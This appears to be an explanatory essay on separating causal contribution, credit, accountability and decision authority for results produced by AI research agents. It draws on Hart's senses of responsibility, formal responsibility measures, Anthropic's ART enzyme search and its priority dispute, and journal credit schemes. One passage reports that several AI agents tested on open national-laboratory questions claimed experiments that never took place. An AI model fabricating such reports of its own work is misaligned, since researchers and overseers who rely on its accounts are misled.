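# Causal Credit and Institutional Responsibility in AI-Assisted Science: Who Produced a Result and Who Should Decide Its Use

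## Four questions about a result made with AI

AI-assisted science is research in which artificial intelligence systems do part of the intellectual work, such as forming hypotheses, running analyses, proving theorems or picking the next experiment. For a long time, scientists' programs only carried out steps that a person had specified in advance. AI research agents, which carry out research steps with little human direction, can now produce findings that would have earned a human scientist authorship. People disagree about what follows from this, but they are often arguing about different things. One person may mean that the agent deserves recognition, another that someone must answer for the finding if it is wrong, and a third that someone must control what happens to it. The debate spans moral philosophy, publication ethics, patent law and the regulation of hazardous research, and "responsible"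 means something different in each.

In a hypothetical case, a university team wants a new antibiotic against a bacterium that existing drugs no longer kill. The team hires a company's AI research agent, gives it a description of the bacterium, chemical data and a computing budget, and lets it work. After some days, the agent proposes a compound that nobody on the team would have thought of. The team makes the compound, and it kills the bacterium in a dish. A further test suggests that the compound may also be toxic to people.

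In a similar real case, OpenAI, the company PerturbAI and Scripps Research announced in October 2026 that OpenAI's agents had analyzed data on how cells respond when individual genes are disrupted and, in 32 minutes, identified a possible drug target for neurodegenerative disease. The findings still need experimental confirmation, as The News International noted in *OpenAI agents uncover brain disease leads*.

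One question is who or what caused the antibiotic result. A party's causal contribution is what it did that affected whether or how the result came about. This is a matter of fact, and often of degree. Many parties contributed here. The agent picked out the compound, the team chose the bacterium and did the laboratory work, the developer (the company that built the agent) made the search possible, and earlier chemists produced the data.

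Who should get the credit? Causal credit is the recognition a party receives for bringing about a result. It depends on both the facts about what caused the result and each field's conventions about which contributions count. Under those conventions, two researchers who framed the search and ran the tests may receive credit, while the agent and the chemists whose data it used receive none.

Who answers for the result? Accountability is the duty to explain, defend and correct the result, and to bear the consequences if it is wrong or harmful. If the published paper understates the toxicity and a technician in another laboratory falls ill, someone has to reply to the journal and produce the records, and someone may have to pay compensation.

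Who may decide what happens to the result? Decision authority is the right to decide whether a result is published, withheld, licensed, applied or stopped. Different institutions often hold different parts of this authority. For example, a journal decides what it publishes, a licensing office negotiates with manufacturers, and a regulator rules on trials in patients.

The answers can name four different parties. The agent may have contributed most to finding the compound, while the two researchers get the credit. The university, which employs them and runs the laboratory, may have to answer for the injury. A drug regulator that had no part in the discovery may decide whether any patient ever takes the compound. If a chemist had worked alone, the first three answers would usually have been the same person, which may be why people often treat the questions as one. The answers already differed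 in large laboratories. An AI agent separates them further because it can be the main cause of a result that, on the usual view, it cannot be held accountable for.

### Hart and the drunken captain

Much of the sliding between these questions comes from the different uses of the word "responsible". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart sorted these uses in a 1967 article that began with a story about a sea captain, which Karin Boxer reprints and annotates in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of everyone on the ship. On his last voyage he was drunk every night, and he was responsible for the loss of the ship with all aboard. Rumour had it that he was insane, but the doctors thought him responsible for his actions. He always maintained that exceptional winter storms were responsible for the loss. A criminal court found him responsible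 for negligence, a civil court found him responsible for the loss of life and property, and he is morally responsible for many deaths.

The captain's duty to keep people safe is role-responsibility. It comes with a place or office, though Hart used "role" loosely enough to include two friends on a mountain who agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps. He thought the word "responsibility" belonged to duties that need care or attention over a longer time, so a soldier told to pick up one piece of litter has a duty but hardly a responsibility.

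Both the drinking and the storms were responsible for the wreck in the causal sense. A storm has neither a mind nor duties, so being responsible in this sense doesn't imply having either. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), which adapts Hart's scheme to AI systems, requires only that a party be *a* cause of an event, not the only cause or the most important one. Hart noticed that to say a living person *was* responsible for an outcome is to speak of causes, whereas to say that he *is* responsible for it is to speak of blame or legal liability. Similarly, "The agent was responsible for the compound" can be a plain report of how the antibiotic was found, but "The agent is responsible for the compound" sounds like a much larger claim, which nothing in the report supports.

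The doctors were speaking of capacity-responsibility, meaning that the captain could understand what law and morality required of him, deliberate about it and act on his decision. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, thinks that this rests on a more basic ability to explain oneself by giving reasons. A person who offers a poor excuse for an action still has that ability. So does someone who is pushed into a bystander, but he has nothing to justify about the collision because it was not something he did for reasons.

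The courts and Hart's closing remark about the deaths concern liability-responsibility, which can be legal or moral. Hart at first equated it with being open to punishment or blame. According to Gardner, he later gave up that definition as too simple and said instead that a liability-responsible person meets a certain range of the conditions for punishment or blame, mostly psychological ones, assuming the remaining conditions hold.

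The question about causes uses the causal sense of responsibility. The question about accountability uses the liability sense, which assumes capacity. It also involves role-responsibility, because somebody must have the duty to explain and correct a result before anything goes wrong with it. Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system can be a cause and have tasks but cannot have duties or liability, because it is not a moral agent (a being that can understand duties and act on them). An institution such as a university can have both duties and liability.

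Credit fits Hart's list less neatly, since his captain did nothing that deserved it. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg, who was cataloguing the senses of "responsibility" in the same decade, counted praise and reward alongside blame and punishment among the responses a responsible person is open to. Credit is therefore the positive form of the liability sense. It means that a party brought something about and that a favourable response to that party is appropriate.

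The list does not include decision authority. Role-responsibility comes nearest, because a captain could not carry out his duty to his passengers without the power to give orders about the ship. Yet Hart defines a role by its duties, and a duty to look after something need not include a right to decide its future. The technician who must keep the antibiotic safely locked up has no say over whether the university licenses it. Decision authority better fits what Feinberg called a competence, which Gardner explains through the example of a police chief who cannot marry a couple. The chief may be able to perform the ceremony well, but he lacks the legal standing that a rule gives a justice of the peace. Decision authority is a power of this kind, so being good at a task is not enough to show that someone has it.

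More recent catalogues of responsibility also have no separate entry for who may decide. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) sets out the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which covers what made an event happen, who must answer for it, who is liable, whose duty it was to act, and how trustworthy a person or organisation is. *Responsibility for scientific misconduct in collaborative papers* distinguishes assigned tasks, causal roles and moral or legal blame for co-written scientific papers. A reader who learns that an agent was "responsible" for a discovery can therefore assume that the question of control is also settled, even though nobody has raised it.

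The questions also differ in whether they concern the past or the future. Lawyers distinguish retrospective responsibility, for what has happened, from prospective responsibility, for what should happen, and *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* gives Hart's role sense as an example of the prospective kind. Cause and credit concern how the compound was discovered, while accountability covers both past and future. Decision authority concerns the future use of a drug that no patient has yet taken.

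### How much an agent does alone

How much a system contributes depends partly on how independently people let it work. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, 2026) uses a four-stage scale. The right-hand column below applies this scale to the antibiotic.

| Stage | What the AI does | The search for the antibiotic |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no AI | Nothing | Chemists choose and test compounds themselves |
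| 1: tool | Performs set tasks, without autonomy, under human control | A chemist has a program estimate the toxicity of compounds that she has chosen |
| 2: partly autonomous agent | Acts with significant autonomy, still under human supervision and control | The team sets the target and checks the work; the agent chooses the compounds |
| 3: fully autonomous researcher | Does its own research without substantial human supervision or control | The system decides that this bacterium is worth attacking and runs the project |

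The invented case is at Stage 2, where Resnik and colleagues also place today's agents. They add that some systems could probably work with nearly full autonomy if people allowed it, though with significant limitations.

*ScientistTwo* (Pfister, 2026) describes a set of cooperating agents as fully autonomous. It reports that they form hypotheses, run experiments and write papers without human intervention, and that their papers get higher average ratings than human ones. But AI systems gave those ratings, and a human expert supplies the starting problem, so the system is at Stage 3 in carrying out the work and Stage 2 in choosing it.

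The choice of problem matters more than it may seem. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviews some well-known successes, including a drug candidate for an eye disease and millions of proposed crystal structures. In each, people had specified the problem, provided the data and defined success. The paper's running example is the search for better battery materials, where people decide to optimise one property and leave out another, and the system works from that judgement. Likewise, if the antibiotic team asks only for killing power, the agent will do exactly as asked and rank candidates without considering toxicity.

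Bisht and colleagues dispute claims of autonomy, but not in mathematics, where software can check a proof within seconds. Laboratory findings take longer to check. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, grants that laboratories have confirmed several AI findings, but calls the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal". In *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery*, Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) present OpenScientist, a biomedical system that investigates questions a scientist defines.

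The largest trial of agents working among themselves ran from August to November 2026. Nearly a thousand agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies in twelve weeks, and one laboratory started a journal in which agents were the authors, editors and referees. According to a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), people still set the general directions and budgets, and afterwards had to sort through the output for results that deserved attention. Two AI judges rated a sample of the agents' papers above comparable human preprints for experimental rigour (9.02 against 7.00 out of 10) and slightly below them for novelty. These scores are weak evidence of quality because the judges were also AI systems, and they are less informative than the division of labour between people and agents.

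Measures of how well agents work alone are mixed. OpenAI's internal figures, which TechRadar reported in *OpenAI affirme que ses agents IA peuvent réaliser presque la moitié*, show agents completing 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. These are a company's estimates about its own work, most of it computational. Agents did far worse on open questions from US national laboratories. *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (Le Fil IA, 2026) reports that nine agents made 135 submissions, of which none met all the experts' requirements and 114 failed an integrity check, and that several agents claimed experiments that never took place. This source is a machine-written summary of an article in The Decoder that no person read before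 publication, so its figures need some caution. The two sets of figures are compatible, since an agent can be quick and often right on a well-defined task but unreliable on an open question.

A stage describes how people and a system divide the work as much as it describes the system. *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026) presents a single system that can work beside a scientist or carry out a project from start to finish. It also reports that fully autonomous agents tend to explore few ideas and search short-sightedly. Most research agents therefore belong at Stage 2 for now, though those in mathematics and some purely computational work are closer to Stage 3.

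### Producing a result and deciding its use

If agents move further up this scale, they will be a larger part of the answer to the question about causes. That does not justify handing over control at the same rate, because the right to decide how a result is used has to come from something other than the act of discovery.

Some people resist this because they think makers own what they make, so whoever produced the antibiotic may sell it, publish it or withhold it. Others would give the decision to the most reliable judge, which would be an AI system if one became better than any committee at weighing the drug's benefits against its toxicity. And if capable AI systems have claims of their own, those might include a say in what happens to their work.

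## What it means to say that a system produced a result

Anyone who claims control of a discovery because they or their AI system made it first has to show that this is true. The usual check is the but-for test, which counts a party as a cause of a result if the result would not have occurred without that party's actions. In the antibiotic case, the agent was a cause of the finding if the team would have found nothing without it. The earlier chemists were also causes if the agent could not have worked without their data.

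Whether a system produced a result depends on how one describes the result. Suppose a team found a compound with an AI agent's help, but would have found it four years later by ordinary screening. The agent brought the discovery forward by four years, but made no difference to whether the team found the compound. People who argue about whether an AI system "really" discovered something often have different results in mind.

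### Measuring a share

The but-for test fails when either of two parties would have been enough to produce the result. Suppose the team gives the same chemical dataset to two agents, A and B, and both propose the same compound. Without A, the team would still have had the compound from B, and without B, it would have had it from A. By the but-for test, the dataset contributed to the result but neither agent did. That can't be right, because the team would have had no compound if neither agent had searched the data.

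The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a repair in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). They allow some other facts to change before asking the but-for question. If the team switches B off, for example, the result depends on A. A party's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the result depends on that party. Agents A and B each need one change, so each has degree 1/2. The dataset needs none, so its degree is 1. A party has degree 0 if no such changes could make the result depend on it. In Chockler and Halpern's election example, if a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, the result depends on each of her supporters, so each has degree 1. If she wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before the result depended on any one vote, so each voter has degree 1/6. "Responsibility" here has only Hart's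 causal sense, and a high degree does not imply blame.

An alternative measure comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in 1953 how to divide a group's winnings among its members. To calculate it, we list every order in which the parties could arrive one at a time. In each order, we give full credit for the result to the party whose arrival first makes it possible. A party's Shapley value is its average credit over all the orders. D, A and B can arrive in six orders.

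| Order of arrival | Party that completes the result |
|---|---|
| D, A, B | A |
| D, B, A | B |
| A, D, B | D |
| A, B, D | D |
| B, D, A | D |
| B, A, D | D |

The dataset completes the result in four of the six orders and each agent in one, so the dataset gets 2/3 and agents A and B get 1/6 each. On the same facts, agent A scores half as much as the dataset on Chockler and Halpern's measure but only a quarter as much on Shapley's. Two people could therefore agree on every detail of the search and still disagree about whether the agent's contribution was large.

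Neither measure is mistaken. Chockler and Halpern's degrees measure how close each party was to being decisive, and they need not add up to 1 (here they add up to 2). Shapley values always divide a fixed total, so they are better for splitting a licence fee. An agent's Shapley value also falls faster as the number of capable agents grows. If a third agent finds the compound too, each agent's Chockler-Halpern degree is 1/3, while its Shapley value is 1/12 and the dataset's is 3/4. An agent that many others could have replaced therefore gets a small share, however clever its search was.

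Neither measure reflects skill. If five parties were all necessary, each has a degree of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/5, whether it supplied the central idea or the electricity. Most people who ask what a system contributed want to know more than that, so they also need a description of what each party did.

### The enzyme search of September 2026

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that Claude agents had found an unusual system in the DNA of jumbo phages, very large viruses that infect bacteria. In this system, the gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, sits next to a partner gene and an array, or row, of evenly spaced DNA repeats. Anthropic named the family array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART. The array looks somewhat like part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind today's best-known gene-editing tool.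 *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the work as done "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

The scientists also chose what to look for. They asked for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, according to a CNN story carried by Scripps News. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a New York Times story carried by The Irish Times, reports that they gave the agents five known examples. The instructions pointed the agents towards undescribed partner genes beside the enzyme but did not mention repeats, according to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*.

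The agents then worked for about 21 hours without human intervention. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Anthropic's technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a survey of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. Over 949 sessions, the agents wrote their own search software and gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases. They narrowed these to about 3,500 candidate systems and then to 20 (Goel 2026, *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*), and wrote a report on each of the 20 for people to read.

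The discovery came from a single step. A supervising agent sent another agent to check the DNA just in front of the genes for an odd group of these enzymes. The second agent loaded that DNA as a long string of the letters A, C, G and T, and noted in its log that it could see repeats "by eye". It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, compared the pattern with known systems and searched the literature before filing its report.

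People did more from then on. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the technical report on a second phase, in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Human scientists did all the laboratory work and made the final interpretation, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*. Their experiments showed that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs, but not that the enzyme is active. Nobody yet knows what ART does for the virus.

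Anthropic also stated that its scientists' involvement "was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work". This fits the first phase but leaves out the second. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more accurate when he wrote that the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude".

The search also depended on earlier work by people outside the company. Biologists had collected and sequenced the DNA in the public databases. In 2021, a team including Abby Korn and Jason Gill published the genome of a jumbo phage called MarsHill, identified the enzyme in it, and proposed an RNA associated with the enzyme. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) explains that they did not describe the repeats or the partner gene. The evidence that the array is active during infection also came from other researchers' measurements. In one phage, the short RNAs made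 up as much as 8% of all viral RNA fifteen minutes after infection.

#### The runs that missed it

Anthropic's team ran the whole search ten more times. SMARTmania reports that the agents reached the same group of enzymes almost every time, but they never loaded the DNA in front of the genes, so they missed the array in all ten runs.

The team also gave seven of its models the relevant sequences and asked them to describe the system. The models recognised the repeats easily, but it was harder to get them to look at the repeats in the first place. With the DNA pasted into the prompt, the four most capable models noticed the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. When the same DNA was in files and analysis tools were available, one model's rate fell to 32%, according to Infobae. In 39% of its attempts, that model never read a stretch long enough to contain more than one repeat.

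In the original run, the agent that read the DNA passes the but-for test, since nothing suggests that another session would have caught the same thing. The more general causal claim, that Claude finds such things when people ask it to search, has much weaker support. One success in eleven searches is a low rate, though the sample is small. If each search had a one-in-four chance of success, ten misses in a row would still happen about one time in eighteen. Yoon and colleagues conclude that language models can "autonomously detect anomalies", but they have shown only that this happened once, which is still interesting, and that it could easily not have happened.

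### Had someone already found it?

Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who works on computational biology at the University of Copenhagen, said that his own group had already spent four years on these systems. He had come across the enzymes in jumbo phages in 2022, and the group nicknamed them "jumbotrons". He said they had known about the repeats for more than a year but had not yet published. For the past three years they had also regularly used Claude for tasks such as writing code and drafting manuscripts. The Irish Times reports that Mestre had shared with Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript on jumbotrons, as well as the group's analysis of the infection data that Anthropic's agents later used. He was concerned that Anthropic had trained later models on this material.

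Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to such transcripts. The first claim is consistent with Mestre's account, because his work was unpublished. The other two, if true, rule out the route he feared, but no outsider has reported checking them.

Mestre told CNN that he was not accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking the work and could not show that it had. He now thinks it more plausible that prior knowledge and human direction played a larger part than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told The New York Times that many people in the field already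 knew of these systems.

The dispute mixes three possible accounts of what happened. Anthropic's agents may have found the array independently, in which case Mestre's group came first but did not causally contribute to the company's finding. Information from his group may have reached the model through training, which would make his work one of the causes, much like the dataset in the worked example. Or the company's biologists may have known enough to direct the search to a promising place, in which case part of the contribution came from the people who wrote the prompt rather than from the agents.

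The ten failed searches are some evidence against the suspicions that training or the prompt led the agents to the array of repeats. If the model had learned in training that these enzymes sit beside such an array, agents that reached the enzymes would probably have looked for it more often than once in eleven searches. If the prompt had steered them there, and the reruns used the same prompt, they should also have succeeded more often. The failures don't rule out either explanation, because a model can draw on something from its training in one run and not in the next, and the figures are Anthropic's own.

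Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) notes that a version of the technical report appeared on 11 October on bioRxiv, where biologists post papers before peer review. As of 16 October, outsiders could not compare it with Mestre's work, which was still unpublished. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that Anthropic had used his material. A mathematician had raised a similar worry about OpenAI's claim to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

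### Finding a solution and finding where it is

A simpler confusion arose earlier, in October 2025, when the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and had made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". He explained that "open" on his site meant only that he personally knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. The Decoder reported that Weil's post disappeared and that the researchers who had repeated the claim admitted the mistake.

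The but-for test makes short work of the original claim. Without GPT-5 the proofs would still have existed, because mathematicians had already written them. Without those mathematicians GPT-5 would have had nothing to find. GPT-5 did cause something, namely that Bloom and his readers learned of solutions scattered through the literature. That was useful work, and the mathematician Terence Tao regards literature search as one of the best immediate uses of AI in his field. But "found solutions" can describe either achievement, and readers naturally took it to mean the greater one. (The episode is a year old and is no guide to what newer systems can prove.)

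This case differs from the enzyme case in how the system reached the answer. If Claude's agents worked from raw DNA alone, they produced the finding even if Mestre had produced it before them, just as a student who proves a known theorem unaided has still proved it. GPT-5 retrieved solutions that other people had already worked out. Being second therefore does not by itself cancel a causal contribution, but copying the answer changes what the contribution was. A finished paper will often look the same whether the system worked out the answer or copied it.

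### Records that would settle it

A finished result can't show how it was produced, so a causal claim about it requires records of the process. The table below lists the main kinds of records and what outsiders have learned about each in the enzyme case.

| Record | What it helps to establish | What outsiders know about ART |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompts, including earlier drafts | Whether people steered the agents towards the array | The general instruction and the five examples; Anthropic's September report omitted the precise wording |
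| Session logs | What the agents read and looked up before they flagged the pattern | Anthropic's account, with extracts from one agent's log |
| Failed runs | How often the same set-up finds the pattern | Ten repeat searches, all of which missed it |
| Data provenance (where the data came from and who had access to them) | Whether the model had already met Mestre's findings | Anthropic's denial, with no independent check reported |
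| Dated records of rival work | What Mestre's group knew, and when | Reporters for The New York Times saw messages and figures; the manuscript is unpublished |

Prompts matter because a few words can contain most of a discovery. "Look for interesting reverse transcriptases" leaves nearly everything to the agents, but "look for repeats near reverse transcriptases in jumbo phages" would have left them only the last step. Earlier drafts of a prompt also matter, because if a team tries thirty prompts and publishes only the one that worked, readers can't see that the team contributed by choosing it.

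Logs are the most direct evidence of what an agent did, and Yoon and colleagues use the transcripts to argue that Claude identified ART by examining the sequences directly. They also trace this identification to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is decent evidence that the agent recognised the pattern from the text it was reading. It is weaker evidence about why the supervising agent picked that region, and training can influence a model without any mention of it appearing in a log.

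An experiment can provide better evidence than a log because the but-for test concerns what would have happened otherwise. Researchers could plant invented repeat arrays, which no biologist could have described before, in artificial genomes and count how often the agents find them. They could also repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre first shared his drafts. If that model found the array about as often, his material would be unlikely to explain the success. But because the success rate is so low, a fair comparison might take dozens of searches, each using about 200 million tokens (the units of text a model processes).

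Software can keep part of this record automatically. *Test Driving Claude Science* (2026) repeats Anthropic's claim that Claude Science, an application the company released in June 2026, can trace every step from raw data to finished figure. Such a trail would help someone check an analysis, but it would not settle Mestre's complaint, which concerns what went into the model before the analysis started.

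Training records are the hardest to obtain. The developer holds them, has commercial reasons to keep them private, and in this case is also making the claim. An independent examiner could search the training data for phrases from Mestre's drafts and report only whether they appear, without exposing either side's secrets. Mestre would have to provide dated copies of the drafts. Until someone does a check like this, it is fair to say that Claude's agents picked out the array in a search that people set up, and that the search was probably independent, though this is unproven.

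### Is there a single discoverer?

The question in headlines about the case was whether Claude or Mestre had made the discovery. It reflects an old view that each discovery has one discoverer, who does the important part through some special ability. William Whewell, the nineteenth-century philosopher of science, wrote of "some happy thought" whose origin we cannot trace. Popular accounts of penicillin fit this view. In them, Alexander Fleming returns from holiday in 1928, sees that mould has killed the bacteria in a dish, and understands what it means.

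In the enzyme search, it is hard to say which agent, or what, would take Fleming's place as the discoverer. One session read the DNA because another had sent it there. Both ran on the same model, which missed the array in ten further searches. "Claude" could mean the one session, the 949 sessions together, the model they shared, or the model along with the software that let its copies divide up the work. This choice doesn't arise with a human discoverer, because the person who had the idea is also the one who can answer questions about it afterwards.

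The discovery also happened in stages. Korn, Gill and their co-authors described the enzyme in 2021. Mestre's group noticed the repeats by 2025, if his account is right, and Anthropic's agents picked them out in 2026. The company's scientists then showed that the array yields separate RNAs. Whoever works out what the system does will have a strong claim to have discovered the most important thing about it. Similarly, Fleming saw what the penicillin mould did, but Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and their colleagues at Oxford turned penicillin into a medicine more than ten years later.

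Some contributions matter more than others, and an account that names forty contributors hides this. A community also needs to know whom to praise, and whom to question when a finding turns out to be wrong. These are good reasons to rank contributions rather than treat everyone involved as an equal member of a collective, but they don't show that the ranking must have exactly one name at the top. Neither Fleming's observation nor the Oxford group's purification of penicillin would have saved a patient without the other.

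Naming a single discoverer also works badly when an AI system is involved. Saying that the system discovered ART leaves out the people who chose the enzyme family and ran the experiments, while saying that those people discovered it with a tool leaves out that an agent noticed the array when none of them had. It is more accurate to say what each party did: Anthropic's scientists chose the target, an agent recognised the repeats, and the scientists tested what the array does. Each of these claims can be checked against the prompts and logs, and if Mestre's suspicion proves correct, only some of them will have to change.

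## Scientific credit and who can receive it

Even if prompts, logs and training records showed exactly what each party did in the enzyme search, people could still disagree about who deserves recognition for it. The technicians who keep a sequencing machine running affect its results, but few journals would list them as authors. The conventions for assigning credit developed among people, who want recognition and can use it.

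### What credit does

In 1942 the American sociologist Robert Merton described the norms he thought scientists share. Under the one he called "communism" (later writers often say "communalism"), findings belong to everybody, and scientists should publish them rather than keep them secret. The discoverer gets a claim to recognition instead of control over who uses the findings. For example, physicists still put Newton's name on the laws of motion, but Newton never had a right to decide who could use them.

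Scientists often fall short of this ideal, and Merton saw that patents conflict with it. But it helps explain why scientists care so much about being first. In 1957 he reviewed three centuries of disputes over priority, including Newton's quarrel with Leibniz about who invented calculus. He argued that these disputes arise because science rewards originality with recognition, so a scientist who comes second gets little of it, even if she worked just as hard. He didn't think vanity could explain all the disputes, because modest scientists also fought over priority, and so did colleagues with nothing to gain.

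Recognition also affects who gets jobs and grants, and therefore which problems people work on. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens have argued that rewarding the first finder can spread researchers sensibly over several approaches. Suppose ten laboratories want a better battery and can try one of two methods. Method A has an 80% chance of working and method B has a 30% chance, however many laboratories try them. If a method works, the first laboratory to succeed with it gets all the credit, and each laboratory using it is equally likely to be first. If all ten use A, each can expect 0.8/10, or 0.08, units of credit. A laboratory that switched to B alone could expect 0.3. Others would follow until two or three laboratories were working on B, after which none could do better by switching. The community would then have two chances of getting a better battery, even though each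 laboratory considered only its own credit.

Credit can also distort scientists' choice of problems. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received almost five times as many citations, while the range of topics shrank by 4.63%. They think AI draws effort towards problems with plentiful, measurable data. The comparison can't show that AI caused the extra papers, since energetic scientists may have adopted it sooner. But a young researcher who needs citations has an obvious reason to choose a problem that suits AI.

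Credit also helps readers trace ideas, because they can use the names and citations in a paper to find out where a claim came from and whom to ask about it. This works even if the thing named has no desires, which is why it can be useful to name a microscope in a methods section.

### The CRediT list

A bare list of authors doesn't show what each person did, so it is not much help with tracing. Many journals therefore add a statement based on the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, or CRediT, a list of fourteen kinds of contribution that researchers, publishers and funders drew up in the 2010s. The table below applies the roles to the invented antibiotic search.

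| CRediT roles | Who might fill them in the antibiotic search |
|---|---|
| Conceptualization; methodology | The researchers choose the bacterium, and the agent works out how to search |
| Software; data curation; formal analysis | The agent writes code, cleans the chemical data and ranks compounds |
| Investigation; validation | The researchers make the compound and test it |
| Resources; funding acquisition | The developer supplies the agent, and the researchers win the grant |
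| Supervision; project administration | The senior researcher |
| Visualization; writing the original draft; reviewing and editing | The agent draws the figures and drafts the text, and the researchers revise it |

CRediT separates kinds of work better than it separates important work from routine work. Authors can mark a contribution as leading, equal or supporting, but choosing a compound that nobody else would have thought of still falls under "formal analysis", along with ordinary statistics. Journals use other rules to decide who counts as an author, then ask the authors to divide the CRediT roles. An agent that did the work of half the roles in the table could be credited with none of them, or appear only under "resources", which covers computing and analysis tools.

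### Credit only people, and disclose the AI

Major publication-ethics bodies already hold that only people can be authors and that they must state how they used AI, and many journals follow them. Caparelli Piochi gives the usual reasons in *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. An AI system can't sign a copyright agreement, testify in a misconduct investigation, face professional sanctions or respond to critics. These reasons are about accountability, which authorship rules tie to credit.

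Another argument against crediting an AI system is that it can't benefit from recognition the way a doctoral student who needs a job can. If researchers disclose which system they used and for what, readers can trace the idea without the system receiving credit.

Under this policy, authors have a reason to disclose as little as possible, because readers will credit them with anything they don't attribute to the AI. Caparelli Piochi compares estimates of AI use with rates of disclosure. Liang and colleagues, who examined 950,000 papers, estimated AI use at computer-science venues at 9–16%, while under 3% of papers disclosed it. In a survey of 416 researchers by Dergaa and colleagues, the figures were 37% for use and 14% for disclosure. Much of this use is probably help with writing, which authors may think too minor to mention, so the figures are only weak evidence of how they would report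 a hypothesis that came from an agent. Caparelli Piochi also objects that journals typically ask only whether authors used AI, so authors give the same answer for a grammar check as for an autonomous hypothesis generator.

### Credit AI in proportion to its contribution

If a student had noticed the repeats beside the enzyme genes, her colleagues would have expected her name on the paper. Those who want to credit AI in proportion to its intellectual contribution ask why an agent should receive no credit for the same act. They can also argue that leaving the agent out gives its users credit for an idea they did not have, which may mislead anyone deciding whether to hire them.

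King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, supplies a factual premise for this view. Ross King led the project that built Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes in the 2000s. Adam represented competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robots, and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King calls it the first machine to make new scientific discoveries through such cycles. By contrast, he classes AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, as predictive rather than autonomous, because people gave it its problem, training data and measure of success.

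King's claim is about what Adam caused, and it does not follow that Adam should receive the credit. The papers reporting Adam's findings named King and his human colleagues as authors.

Caparelli Piochi turns the idea of proportion into a scheme with four levels.

| Level | What the system does | Example | Form of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: tool | Carries out computations that people specify | AlphaFold | Citation or a mention in the methods section |
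| 2: assistant | Suggests or filters options, and a person decides | A language model used for brainstorming | Acknowledgement with details of the model |
| 3: collaborator | Generates hypotheses and designs experiments, and people validate them | AI co-scientists | Structured statement of the AI's contribution |
| 4: autonomous discoverer | Does research from start to finish and originates the core findings | Autonomous laboratories | Separate AI contributor section and a statement of human accountability |

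The scheme does not go as far as some supporters of proportional credit want. Even at Level 4, *Credit Where Credit Is Due* opposes listing an AI system as an author. Only the detail of the record increases from level to level, so the scheme is an improved form of disclosure.

Some projects are also hard to assign to a single level. The first phase of the enzyme search, in which agents worked alone for 21 hours, looks like Level 4, but the second, in which people directed the analysis, is closer to Level 3. A journal could accept a separate statement for each phase. A percentage share, such as "60% Claude", would require a measure of contribution, and reasonable measures give different results even when the only contributors are a dataset and two agents.

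### Credit the builders

AlphaFold is at the lowest level of that scheme, yet its makers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind, received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures. The other half went to David Baker for designing new proteins. The committee rewarded the invention of a method. AlphaFold's database now holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and a biologist who uses one to explain a disease gets the credit for the explanation.

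The case for treating research agents the same way is that somebody had to invent them, and invention is a familiar reason for praise. Caparelli Piochi compares an AI system that makes a Nobel-worthy discovery to a telescope, since committees give prizes to the people who built the instrument. Recognition can also influence the people who build a system in a way that it can't influence the system itself. Caparelli Piochi wants funders to value building scientific AI as they value building experimental apparatus.

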